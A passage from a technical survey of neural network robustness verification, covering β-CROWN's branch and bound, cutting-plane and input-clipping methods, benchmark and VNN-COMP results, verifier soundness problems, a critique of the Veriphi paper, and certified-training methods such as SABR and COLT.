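The splits cause a further difficulty. Suppose that, in the subproblem where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the backward pass arrives at m ≥ 1 − x₁ − x₂. Every input in that subproblem then has a margin of at least 1. But the final step minimises over the whole square, picks x₁ = x₂ = 1, and returns −1, although that input belongs to the other subproblem. β-CROWN corrects this by adding a multiple of the split condition:

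m ≥ 1 − x₁ − x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂), for any β ≥ 0.

The added term is never positive in this subproblem, so the bound stays valid there. Its minimum over the square is 1 − 2|1 − β|, which rises from −1 at β = 0 to 1 at β = 1. In a real network each split neuron has its own β, which enters the backward pass at that neuron's layer. Wang and colleagues optimize all the α and β values together with 20 gradient steps. The optimization need not converge, because any allowed values give a sound bound.

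With optimal α and β and fixed neuron ranges, β-CROWN's bound equals the optimum of the triangle LP with the split conditions included. The barrier that Salman and colleagues measured therefore still applies to each subproblem, and β-CROWN overcomes it only by splitting.

The verifier can split quickly because a backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications and a graphics card can bound many subproblems at once. Wang and colleagues used batches of 256 for the larger convolutional networks from the SDP-FO paper and 1,024 or 4,096 for the smaller ones. To choose the next neuron to split, the verifier makes a rough estimate for every candidate, computes quick bounds for the best few, and picks the one that improves the bounds most.

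β-CROWN was much faster than an older branch-and-bound verifier that relied on an LP solver. On 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, the older verifier averaged about 1,000 branches in 2,368 seconds and hit the one-hour limit on 36% of the properties, while β-CROWN averaged 208,000 branches in 118 seconds and hit the limit on 3%. The graphics card explains only part of the speedup, because β-CROWN on a single processor core still averaged 249 seconds and hit the limit on 4%.

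β-CROWN settles every case if given enough time. Once it has split all the unstable neurons, each subproblem is linear and the best β gives the exact minimum. Some combinations of splits contradict each other, so no image satisfies them. The bound on such a subproblem grows without limit, and the verifier discards it.

In practice the search usually finishes or times out long before that point. If it times out, the lowest bound among the unfinished subproblems is still valid for the whole box, so a complete verifier stopped early works as a sound incomplete one.

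β-CROWN could recompute the range of every hidden neuron in every subproblem, which would tighten all the triangles. Wang and colleagues found that this took too long on their networks, so they computed all the ranges once at the start and afterwards updated only the ranges of the neurons they split.

### Results on the SDP-FO networks

Wang and colleagues tested seven of the networks that Dathathri and colleagues had trained, six for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and one for MNIST. The hardest was CNN-B-Adv, the larger adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. On it, β-CROWN certified 46.5% of images, averaging 32 seconds per image. SDP-FO had certified 32.8%, and Wang and colleagues gave its running time as more than 25 hours per image. PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes small groups of neurons jointly, certified 38.0% in 344 seconds per image, using 20 processor cores as well as a graphics card. Accuracy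 under attack was 65.0%, so β-CROWN left 18.5% of images undecided.

The 25-hour figure assumes that SDP-FO runs to convergence for every class. Most runs finish sooner, so the real average was probably lower, but not by enough to change the comparison.

The accuracies come from different samples: Dathathri and colleagues tested SDP-FO on 500 test images, while Wang and colleagues quoted those results and tested β-CROWN and PRIMA on 200. Attack accuracy on CNN-B-Adv was 64.0% on the larger sample and 65.0% on the smaller, so the two samples seem about equally hard, and β-CROWN's lead of almost 14 points over SDP-FO is too large to be due to sampling. Its lead on CNN-A-Mix is only 1.9 points, which sampling could explain.

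Wang and colleagues also compared β-CROWN and SDP-FO directly on 100 images for each of two networks, computing bounds against only the highest-scoring wrong class. β-CROWN gave the tighter bound on every image after three minutes, while SDP-FO took 178 minutes on average.

For the MNIST network, CNN-A-Adv, the radius also differs. The 87.8% that SDP-FO reached in 2020 is for ε = 0.1, while β-CROWN's 70.5% is for ε = 0.3, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. At ε = 0.3, Wang and colleagues quote 43.4% for SDP-FO, 27 points below β-CROWN. Attack accuracy falls from 95.2% at ε = 0.1 to 76.5% at ε = 0.3.

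### What splitting contributed

Wang and colleagues also ran simpler methods on the same 200 images, so their results let us separate the effect of the relaxation from that of the search. All the methods below relax one neuron at a time.

| Method | Certified, MNIST CNN-A-Adv | Certified, CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | Seconds per image, CNN-B-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, no splits | 1.0% | 21.5% | 0.5 |
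| CROWN with optimised slopes and neuron ranges, no splits | 14.0% | 21.5% | 5.5 |
| LP solver using those ranges, no splits | 14.0% | 21.5% | 977 |
| Splits, with β switched off | 66.0% | 38.5% | 64 |
| Splits, with β (β-CROWN) | 70.5% | 46.5% | 32 |

On CNN-B-Adv, the LP solver took about 16 minutes per image and did no better than CROWN, which took half a second. Splitting added 17 points without β, and β added another eight. On the MNIST network, better slopes and ranges added 13 points and splitting added 52.

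A tighter relaxation also helps. PRIMA gained 16.5 points over CROWN on CNN-B-Adv without any splits, nearly the same as splitting without β, but took five times as long. The semidefinite relaxation gained about 11 points and took much longer still. The large improvement of 2021 therefore came mainly from search, because a loose bound that the verifier could compute hundreds of thousands of times was more useful than a tight one it could compute only once.

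The limits of branch and bound do not depend on neuron count alone. On a fully connected MNIST network with eight layers of 100 neurons, β-CROWN certified 62.0% of 1,000 images, while accuracy under attack was 82.0%. This 20-point gap is slightly wider than the one on CNN-B-Adv, even though the MNIST network has only a small fraction of the neurons.

### Cutting planes

Later verifiers kept the fast search and tightened the relaxation inside it. One way is to add cutting planes, or cuts. Each unstable ReLU gets an indicator p that equals 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The problem is exact if p must be 0 or 1, but the LP relaxation also allows any value in between. A cut is an extra linear inequality that excludes some of these in-between values but no real on/off pattern.

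For the example network, adding the two tighter inequalities from the first section gives such a cut, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, which completes the proof without splits.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends β-CROWN to accept any such inequality, including ones that link neurons in distant layers. Each cut gets a non-negative multiplier, which works like β. The cuts come from a commercial mixed-integer solver, which runs on ordinary processors with its own branching disabled while branch and bound continues on the graphics card. Because the cuts get stronger as the solver works, GCP-CROWN handles the easiest subproblems first and leaves the hard ones until better cuts arrive.

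On the 100 CIFAR-10 properties above, cuts reduced the average number of branches from 208,000 to about 2,600 and the average time from 118 seconds to four, and no property timed out. On CNN-B-Adv, however, certified accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 48.5%. On larger networks, the mixed-integer solver may return no cuts before time runs out.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025; presented at NeurIPS 2024) introduced BICCOS, which removes the need for that solver by taking cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved that no violation exists when neurons A and B are both off. Any violation must then have at least one of them on, so p_A + p_B ≥ 1 holds wherever a violation could still exist. Unlike an ordinary cut, this one excludes real inputs, but only those the verifier has already proved safe.

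Such a cut is useless in the tree that produced it, because every other subproblem there already has A or B on. BICCOS therefore tries to strengthen the cut by dropping the splits that improved the bound least and computing the bound again. If the proof still succeeds without the condition on A, the cut becomes p_B = 1, which helps in every subproblem where the verifier has not yet split B. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees from different starting neurons before the main search. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others and is usually not redundant there.

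### Clipping the input region

β-CROWN computes each neuron's range once and does not update it during the search, which also loosens its bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates these ranges during the search with little extra computation. The backward pass already produces linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the pixels, so each split gives a linear condition that the inputs in that subproblem must satisfy.

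In a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, a split might require 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Another neuron receives x₁ + x₂, which had an upper limit of 2 before the split. Since x₂ is at least −1, the condition implies x₁ ≤ 0.5. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box to this bound, which lowers the neuron's upper limit to 1.5. "Complete clipping" maximises x₁ + x₂ directly under the condition. The maximum is at x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 1, which lowers the limit to 0.5.

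Relaxed clipping changes one shared box and then re-evaluates every neuron's stored linear bounds over it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds from scratch.

Complete clipping solves a small optimisation problem for each neuron. With one condition, the method has to choose only one multiplier. The best value is one of a short list of points where the slope changes, so the method can find it by sorting the list. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds and gave bounds about as accurate as those from a commercial LP solver limited to ten iterations, which took 2.47 seconds. In some cases clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%.

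### Scores from 2020 to 2024

The table gives results for the seven networks under successive verifiers. All the networks except the first are for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The rerun of β-CROWN comes from the BICCOS experiments.

| Network | SDP-FO, 2020 | PRIMA, 2021 | β-CROWN, 2021 | GCP-CROWN, 2022 | β-CROWN rerun, 2024 | BICCOS, 2024 | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | none (2–3 h per class) | not stated | 3 min | 200 s | 200 s | 200 s | |
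| MNIST CNN-A-Adv, ε = 0.3 | 43.4% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CNN-A-Adv | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 45.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 40.0% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 39.6% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 47.8% | 48.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 32.8% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 47.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
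| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 46.0% | 53.5% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 56.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

Wang and colleagues presumably used a three-minute limit for the β-CROWN accuracies they reported in 2021, but they state that limit only for their plots of bounds and for two other verifiers.

The gap between certified and attack accuracy, averaged over the seven networks, was 18 points with SDP-FO, 9 with β-CROWN, 5 with GCP-CROWN and 3 with BICCOS. On four of the networks, the remaining gap is only 1 or 1.5 points, which is two or three images out of 200, and on MNIST it is also two images. A stronger attack might succeed on some of these images. CNN-B-Adv has improved the most since 2021 but still has a gap of 10.5 points, about a third of its original size.

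Faster computers and better code explain little of the progress after 2021. When Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN, its scores rose by half a point to two points. They used the same splitting rule for β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, so most of the remaining gains must come from the cuts, which tighten the relaxations.

But the division between relaxation and search has become less clear, since BICCOS uses the results of its search to tighten its relaxation. On CNN-B-Adv in the same set of runs, cuts from the mixed-integer solver added 1.5 points to β-CROWN's 47.5%, while BICCOS added seven. A large part of BICCOS's gain came from growing several search trees. Gaps of about a point in the table mean little, because GCP-CROWN's scores moved by up to 1.5 points between the 2022 and 2024 experiments.

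These conditions also favour branch and bound. The networks are small, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all branch-and-bound verifiers are still far from scaling to ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 radius is small too. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that branching, cuts and clipping typically lose effectiveness at larger radii, because the number of unstable neurons grows quickly and the LP relaxation loosens.

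Within those limits, better verifiers have changed the comparison with certified training. With SDP-FO, CNN-B-Adv-4's certified accuracy was eight points below that of the CROWN-IBP network with similar clean accuracy. With BICCOS, it is eight points above on the same weights, though measured on only 200 images. Training methods that use bounds more sparingly have also improved. The IBP-R network in Mao and colleagues' comparison matches CNN-B-Adv-4's 62.0% certified accuracy and has six points more clean accuracy.

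## What the benchmarks measure, and which networks they use

The seven networks in the last table are all verification-agnostic, but many other test sets contain networks trained to be easy to verify, or mix the two kinds under a single score. Excellent results on those test sets may therefore provide little evidence that a verifier works on verification-agnostic networks.

### ERAN and OVAL

For several years, many papers took their networks from two collections, ERAN and OVAL. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, came with MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained normally, adversarially or with the certified training of Mirman and co-workers. The eight-layer MNIST network on which β-CROWN left a 20-point gap is one of the normally trained networks in this collection. The OVAL set has three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Each image has its own radius, chosen by a search so that the problem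 is neither trivial nor hopeless.

The OVAL group trained its networks using Wong and Kolter's LP bound. The 100 CIFAR-10 properties in the previous section come from the OVAL benchmark, so some of the largest speedups there were on networks trained for verification. Cutting planes helped far less on CNN-B-Adv, which had only adversarial training.

### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. Research groups propose benchmarks, each with its own networks, properties and time limits, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for solving a problem, either by proving the property or by finding a valid counterexample. It loses 150 points for an incorrect answer and gets none for a timeout. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark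 gets 100.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 30. α,β-CROWN, which combines β-CROWN with the later cutting-plane methods, won both competitions. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

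Competitors can tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance. Matthias König and co-workers compared verifiers independently, running them more as an ordinary user would, and found that none was best on every problem.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the main image-classification tracks of 2026. Each average time limit is the track's total time divided by its number of problems.

| Track | Networks (parameters) | Training | Radius | Time limit | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
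|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 residual networks (2.5–3.8 million) | Certified, with CROWN | not stated | 100 s | 127 of 200 | 33 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 residual network (3.6 million) | Presumably the same | not stated | 100 s | 139 of 200 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Challenging Certified Training | 6 seven-layer convolutional networks | Certified, with MTL-IBP | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 360 s on average | 27 of 60 | 11 | 63.3% |
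| Vision transformers | 2 (68,000–76,000) | Adversarial, one with a slight interval loss | 1/255 | 100 s | 123 of 200 | 0 | 61.5% |
| CORA | 9 fully connected (0.6 or 1.1 million) | Normal, interval or set-based | not stated | 30 s on average | 25 of 180 | 127 | 84.4% |
| VGG-16 | 1 (138 million) | Normal | varies | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 3 with binary weights (0.9–1.8 million) | Normal | 1 to 15 brightness steps | 480 s | 0 of 45 | 36 | 80.0% |

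The first three tracks test certified training. The vision transformers come closest to the problem that Dathathri and colleagues tackled, because one was trained purely adversarially and the other with a weight of only 0.01 on the interval loss. But they are tiny, and the α,β-CROWN team simplified their design to make verification feasible.

VGG-16 has more parameters than all the other networks in the table combined, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property. Some of these properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. Another track uses a generator attached to a classifier, as in the first section. The generator shears MNIST digits, and six tools solved all 72 problems, though the generator and classifier together have fewer than a million parameters.

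CORA is the only track in the table that varies the training method while keeping the hidden layers the same. Its nine networks have seven layers of 250 neurons and were trained on three datasets, using normal training, interval training or a third method that bounds the outputs with zonotopes, shapes that represent how neurons vary together. The published totals pool all nine networks, so they can't be used to compare the two routes. Most of the solved problems were solved by finding a counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN bounds without splitting, solved 147 problems, only five fewer than α,β-CROWN.

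### Selection, time limits and timeouts

The share of problems a verifier solves depends heavily on how the proposers chose them. For the Challenging Certified Training track, Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95.0% of the 60,000 cases. He then chose ten images per network: two that had taken less than 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. This selection raised the share of unsolved cases from 5% to 30%, and α,β-CROWN solved only 63.3% of the track's problems.

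In the same selection, the number of cases settled depends on the time limit. The original runs settled 24 of the 60 cases within 100 seconds and 42 within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, where the limit averaged 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN settled 38.

Other proposers removed images that were easy to attack, easy to prove, or both. For the vision transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team dropped every image that a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts could break and every image that a CROWN-like bound could prove. For CIFAR-100, they dropped the images that CROWN could prove but kept some with known adversarial examples, which made up about 18% of the total. Removing attackable images raises the share that a verifier can prove, while removing easily proved images lowers it. After either step, that share is no longer a certified accuracy and cannot be compared with one.

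Hardware also affects results, because a faster machine does more work within the same time limit. VNN-COMP matches machines by cost, not speed, so a team can choose either 64 virtual processors without a graphics card or 32 with a graphics card.

Timeouts can even leave the order of two networks undecided. Kaulen trained a standard and a wider network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | Certified if every timeout were robust |
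|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

By convention, a timeout counts as a failure, which is right for someone who needs a guarantee. On that basis the standard network leads by almost six points, but the wider network may be more robust. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of images timed out on either network, so the results there are much less uncertain.

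The number of test images matters most when comparing different networks. For a certified accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about seven points with 200 images, four with 500 and one with 10,000. Two verifiers tested on the same network and images share most of this error, so a gain of two or three points can be real, but two networks tested on different samples don't share it.

The ranking of two networks can also depend on which images are in the denominator. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues ran the verifier GPUPoly on small traffic-sign networks without using the correct labels, so it also certified stable wrong answers. At a radius of about 0.003, it certified correct answers for about 75% of all images on a normally trained convolutional network, and wrong answers for about 1%. They then plotted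 certified correct answers against certified wrong ones over many radii. The normally trained network mostly did better than a slightly less accurate, adversarially trained one when both counts were divided by the total number of images. But the adversarially trained network mostly did better when they divided certified correct answers by the number of correctly classified images, and certified wrong answers by the number of misclassified images.

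### How the radius decides the score

The example network shows how much can depend on the radius alone. Its margin is

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and so far both inputs have ranged from −1 to 1. If they range from −r to r, the amount that each method subtracts from 2.5 grows in proportion to r.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proof succeeds for r below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4r | 0.625 |
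| Triangle LP | 2.5 − 3r | 0.833 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.5 − (1 + √2)r | 1.036 |
| Branch and bound (exact) | 2.5 − 2r | 1.25 |

At r = 0.6 every method succeeds, so a benchmark at that radius would show no advantage in using anything stronger than intervals. At r = 0.8 the LP still succeeds, but at r = 0.9 it fails, although the network is robust at both radii. At r = 1.3 all four fail because the network is no longer robust. A benchmark can distinguish two verifiers only if enough of its images have a radius between their two thresholds. The OVAL group therefore chose a radius for each image, but this means that a score on OVAL does not measure how robust the networks are at any one radius.

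The last threshold, 1.25, is the example's critical radius, meaning that the network is robust on every smaller box and not on any larger one. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues propose estimating this radius for every image and comparing the distributions. Their search runs several verification queries at different radii in parallel and stops those that the first answer makes unnecessary. On 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve.

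Suppose that two networks have log-normal critical radii. The first has a median of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm, and the second has a median of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.8. At radius ε = 0.02, 91% of images are robust on the first network and 61% on the second. At ε = 0.05, the figures are 4% and 19%. Which network is more robust therefore depends on the radius, and a benchmark with a single radius would show only one of the two rankings.

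Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of critical radii on training and test images, and an image with a large critical radius on one network usually had a large one on others. Adversarial training generally improved the distributions but made verification take more computation. Complete verification of their convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs took too long to give reliable distributions. The method therefore works least well on the kind of network that has to be verified after training.

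### Veriphi's claim about CIFAR-10

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, conclude that adversarial training is much better than interval training for certification on CIFAR-10. They trained three networks and checked 512 random test images at each of five radii, first with a quick attack and then with β-CROWN bounds. Their verified accuracies were:

| Training (and radius) | ε = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
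|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 55% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Intervals (2/255) | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial (8/255) | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 58% |

With 512 images the margin of error is about four points, so sampling error cannot explain a difference this large. The experiment's design is a bigger problem. The largest test radius, 0.008, is about 2/255, the smaller of the two usual CIFAR-10 radii, so the results give no evidence about the larger, 8/255. Deshmukh and colleagues also trained the adversarial network at four times the radius they used for the interval-trained network. Dathathri and colleagues had already found that just doubling the training radius makes an adversarially trained network much easier to verify.

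The interval-trained network was no easier to verify than the normally trained one, even at radii well below the one it trained for. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute this to the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, though they acknowledge that the images are also more complex than MNIST's. A failed training run is a more likely explanation, because Gowal and colleagues certified 50% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with interval training and the same number of inputs. The networks were also unusual for work on CIFAR-10, most of which uses convolutional networks. They were small, fully connected and recursive, with roughly 191,000 parameters.

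The percentages are hard to accept. To reach a certified accuracy of 94%, the adversarially trained network would have to classify at least about 94% of unaltered images correctly, well above the accuracy of even the best published network that Gowal and colleagues cited for the same training radius. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report accuracy on unaltered images, and they may have counted only some of the images or checked against the predicted label instead of the true one.

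On MNIST, the share of images verified for the interval-trained network rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. This can't happen with a fixed network and fixed images, because the larger box contains the smaller one. Drawing new images for each radius might move the figure by a few points, but not by 60.

*Veriphi* therefore gives no good reason to prefer adversarial training for certification on CIFAR-10.

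### When the verifier is wrong

All these scores rely on the claimed proofs being correct. People usually discover a false proof only by finding a counterexample. In the competition, a tool loses points for a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

On the vision transformers in 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks and α,β-CROWN's score for the track fell to 61.5. ACT seems more likely to be faulty than to have found proofs that the other tools missed, because it solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems and the organisers recorded ten incorrect answers from it on other tracks. The α,β-CROWN team had warned that this track might not expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed nearly all the images with adversarial examples.

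Another tool, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer says these proofs are unsound, yet the tool earned full marks on two tracks, so "solved" in the competition tables means that a tool gave an answer nobody refuted.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to contain counterexamples that the usual attacks miss. Any proof a verifier reports on such a problem is certainly false. The benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers. In the version used in 2026, α,β-CROWN answered 59 of 60 problems correctly and one incorrectly, but scored lower than Vibecheck, which answered 53 correctly and left the rest open. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave eight incorrect answers.

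A second track with known answers turns 3-SAT puzzles into ReLU networks, much as the hardness proof in the first section does. SuperSimple got 14 of those 100 problems wrong, although it uses only a standard attack and standard bounds. Over the regular track, Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool called Agate. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and Agate had a bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

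Rounding makes some disagreements between tools impossible to settle. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the organisers do not penalise a tool that reported the property as proved. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

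### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The best published figures seem to favour certified training. Kaulen's standard network has 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255. CNN-B-Adv-4, the adversarially trained network with the highest certified accuracy in the previous section, has 72.0% and 62.0%. But Kaulen's network is much larger, and he tested it on 10,000 images with 1,000 seconds for each, while CNN-B-Adv-4 was tested on 200 images with 200 seconds for each. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in accuracy is due to training.

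A comparison that isolates the effect of training needs to use the same architecture, network size, training data and test images for both routes, including the images that are easy to prove or to attack. It also needs the same test radii, preferably several. The results should list clean accuracy, accuracy under a strong attack, certified accuracy and timeouts separately, so that readers can distinguish a vulnerable network from one whose robustness the verifier couldn't determine.

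It is less obvious that the verifier should be the same. CROWN certified far fewer images than interval bounds did on Zhang and colleagues' interval-trained MNIST network, so the choice of a single incomplete verifier could decide the result. It would be fairer to run the same collection of sound verifiers on every network, with the same hardware and total time, and count an image as certified if any of them succeeds. The comparison should also include training time, because certified training does part of its work once, in advance, while verification after training repeats its work for every image.

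Tuning needs the same care. Kaulen and colleagues give each certified training method the same budget for the search over settings, then compare Pareto fronts, the settings where neither clean nor certified accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They guide the search with a quick incomplete verifier because a complete one would take too long to run on every setting. In a comparison of the two routes, this would favour certified training, because a quick verifier can prove robustness for almost no inputs on most adversarially trained networks, so its results would not separate good settings from bad ones.

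## Training that combines attacks with bounds, then verifies by search

Kaulen's standard network for CIFAR-10, from the previous section, combines the two routes. Its training loss, MTL-IBP, adds interval bounds to adversarial training, and α,β-CROWN then proved the images robust by branch and bound. Such training aims for a network that quick bounds can prove robust on only some images. This sacrifices less clean accuracy, and a verifier that can search handles the harder images.

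### Penalising unstable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) developed an early version in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They started from adversarial training and tried to remove whatever slowed down an exact verifier, but their loss included no bound on the network's output. The verifier has to split only unstable neurons, so a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, is probably easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

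If a neuron's input lies between l and u, the product u·l is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. Xiao and colleagues therefore added this penalty for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + u·l).

A neuron with limits −2 and 2 gets a penalty of 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. One with limits 1 and 3 gets −0.999, close to the minimum. A barely unstable neuron, with limits −0.1 and 0.5, gets −0.74. The penalty changes smoothly between these values, so gradient descent can reduce it, whereas a count of unstable neurons has no useful slope. The limits come from interval arithmetic, which can overestimate a neuron's range but never underestimate it, so every neuron that is really unstable is penalized as unstable.

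Xiao and colleagues also made the weights sparser to reduce the number of variables in the solver. The table shows what each step added on a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1. The verifier's time limit was two minutes per image, except in the first row, where it was an hour and only 100 images were tested.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Clean | Certified | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
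| Adversarial | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on large weights (ℓ1) | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| Removal of ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Penalty on unstable neurons | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

Sparser weights accounted for most of the gain in certified accuracy and barely reduced clean accuracy. The penalty on unstable neurons mainly sped up verification, by a factor of 13.

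The penalty had larger drawbacks on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, it nearly tripled certified accuracy, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The network became easier to attack, even though its robustness was easier to prove. At 2/255, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised certified accuracy by only 0.4 points.

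These scores also depend on the two-minute limit. At ε = 0.3, a larger MNIST network resisted attacks slightly better than the small one (93.25% compared with 92.05%), but the verifier proved robustness for only 59.60% of the images it checked, compared with 80.68% for the small network.

### Attacks inside the relaxation

Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). At every training iteration, the verifier relaxes the network and an adversary searches inside the relaxation for points that make the proof fail. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) describes these points as latent adversarial examples that lie inside zonotopes. A latent example consists of values for hidden neurons, and there may be no image that produces them.

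In the example network, m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two hidden outputs add up to at most 2 for any actual input, but the triangle relaxation lets them add up to 3. An ordinary attack finds a smallest margin of 0.5, which is positive, so it finds no adversarial example. A latent attack searches the relaxed set of hidden outputs and finds a point with margin −0.5. Training on that point moves the weights towards a network that the relaxation can prove robust.

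COLT reached 78.4% clean and 60.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, each about seven points higher than CROWN-IBP. Balunovic and Vechev warn that certifying all 10,000 test images with their code can take several days. At 8/255, COLT certified 27.5%, compared with 35% for Shi and colleagues' interval training. IBP-R, which attacks over a region larger than the test box and adds an interval-based penalty on unstable neurons, also certified less than interval training at 8/255.

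### Intervals over a small box

SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) was the first of these combinations to do well at both radii. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, kept interval propagation but applied it to a small part of the perturbation box. For an image x and a ratio λ between 0 and 1, each training step works as follows:

1. Run a PGD attack to find a point x_adv in the full box of radius ε.
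2. Move x_adv to the nearest point x_λ in the box of radius (1 − λ)ε around x.
3. Propagate intervals from the box of radius λε around x_λ, and compute the cross-entropy loss on the resulting worst-case margins.

Step 2 keeps the small box inside the full one. For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 100, the radius is 8 brightness steps and λ = 0.25. If the attack raises the pixel to 108, step 2 moves the centre back to 106, so the small box covers 104 to 108 and still contains the attack point.

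With 3,072 pixel values and λ = 0.5, the small box has 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the full box's volume. A low SABR loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust throughout the full box. This does not weaken the final certificates, because the verifier checks the full box after training.

To see what λ changes, suppose that the attack on the example network stops at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The small box then lets x₁ rise to 1 and x₂ vary by λ on either side of zero. Each ReLU outputs at most 1 + λ, so the interval bound on the margin is

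2.5 − 2(1 + λ) = 0.5 − 2λ.

At λ = 1 this is −1.5, the usual interval bound, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches 0.5, the true minimum. If a weight t again controls how strongly the neurons respond to x₂, the bound becomes 0.5 − 2λt. Lowering t by one unit raises the bound by 2 in ordinary interval training but by only 0.2 when λ = 0.1, so training pushes the network much less strongly to discard x₂. Branch and bound can prove the true margin of 0.5 whatever the value of t.

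In a deep network, shrinking the box helps even more than this example suggests. Müller and colleagues proved that the average interval width after a ReLU grows more than proportionally to the width before it, provided that its inputs are more often negative than positive, as they usually are after training. The ReLU reduces a narrow interval around a negative centre to a single point, because the whole interval lies below zero, while a wider one reaches above zero and keeps some of its width.

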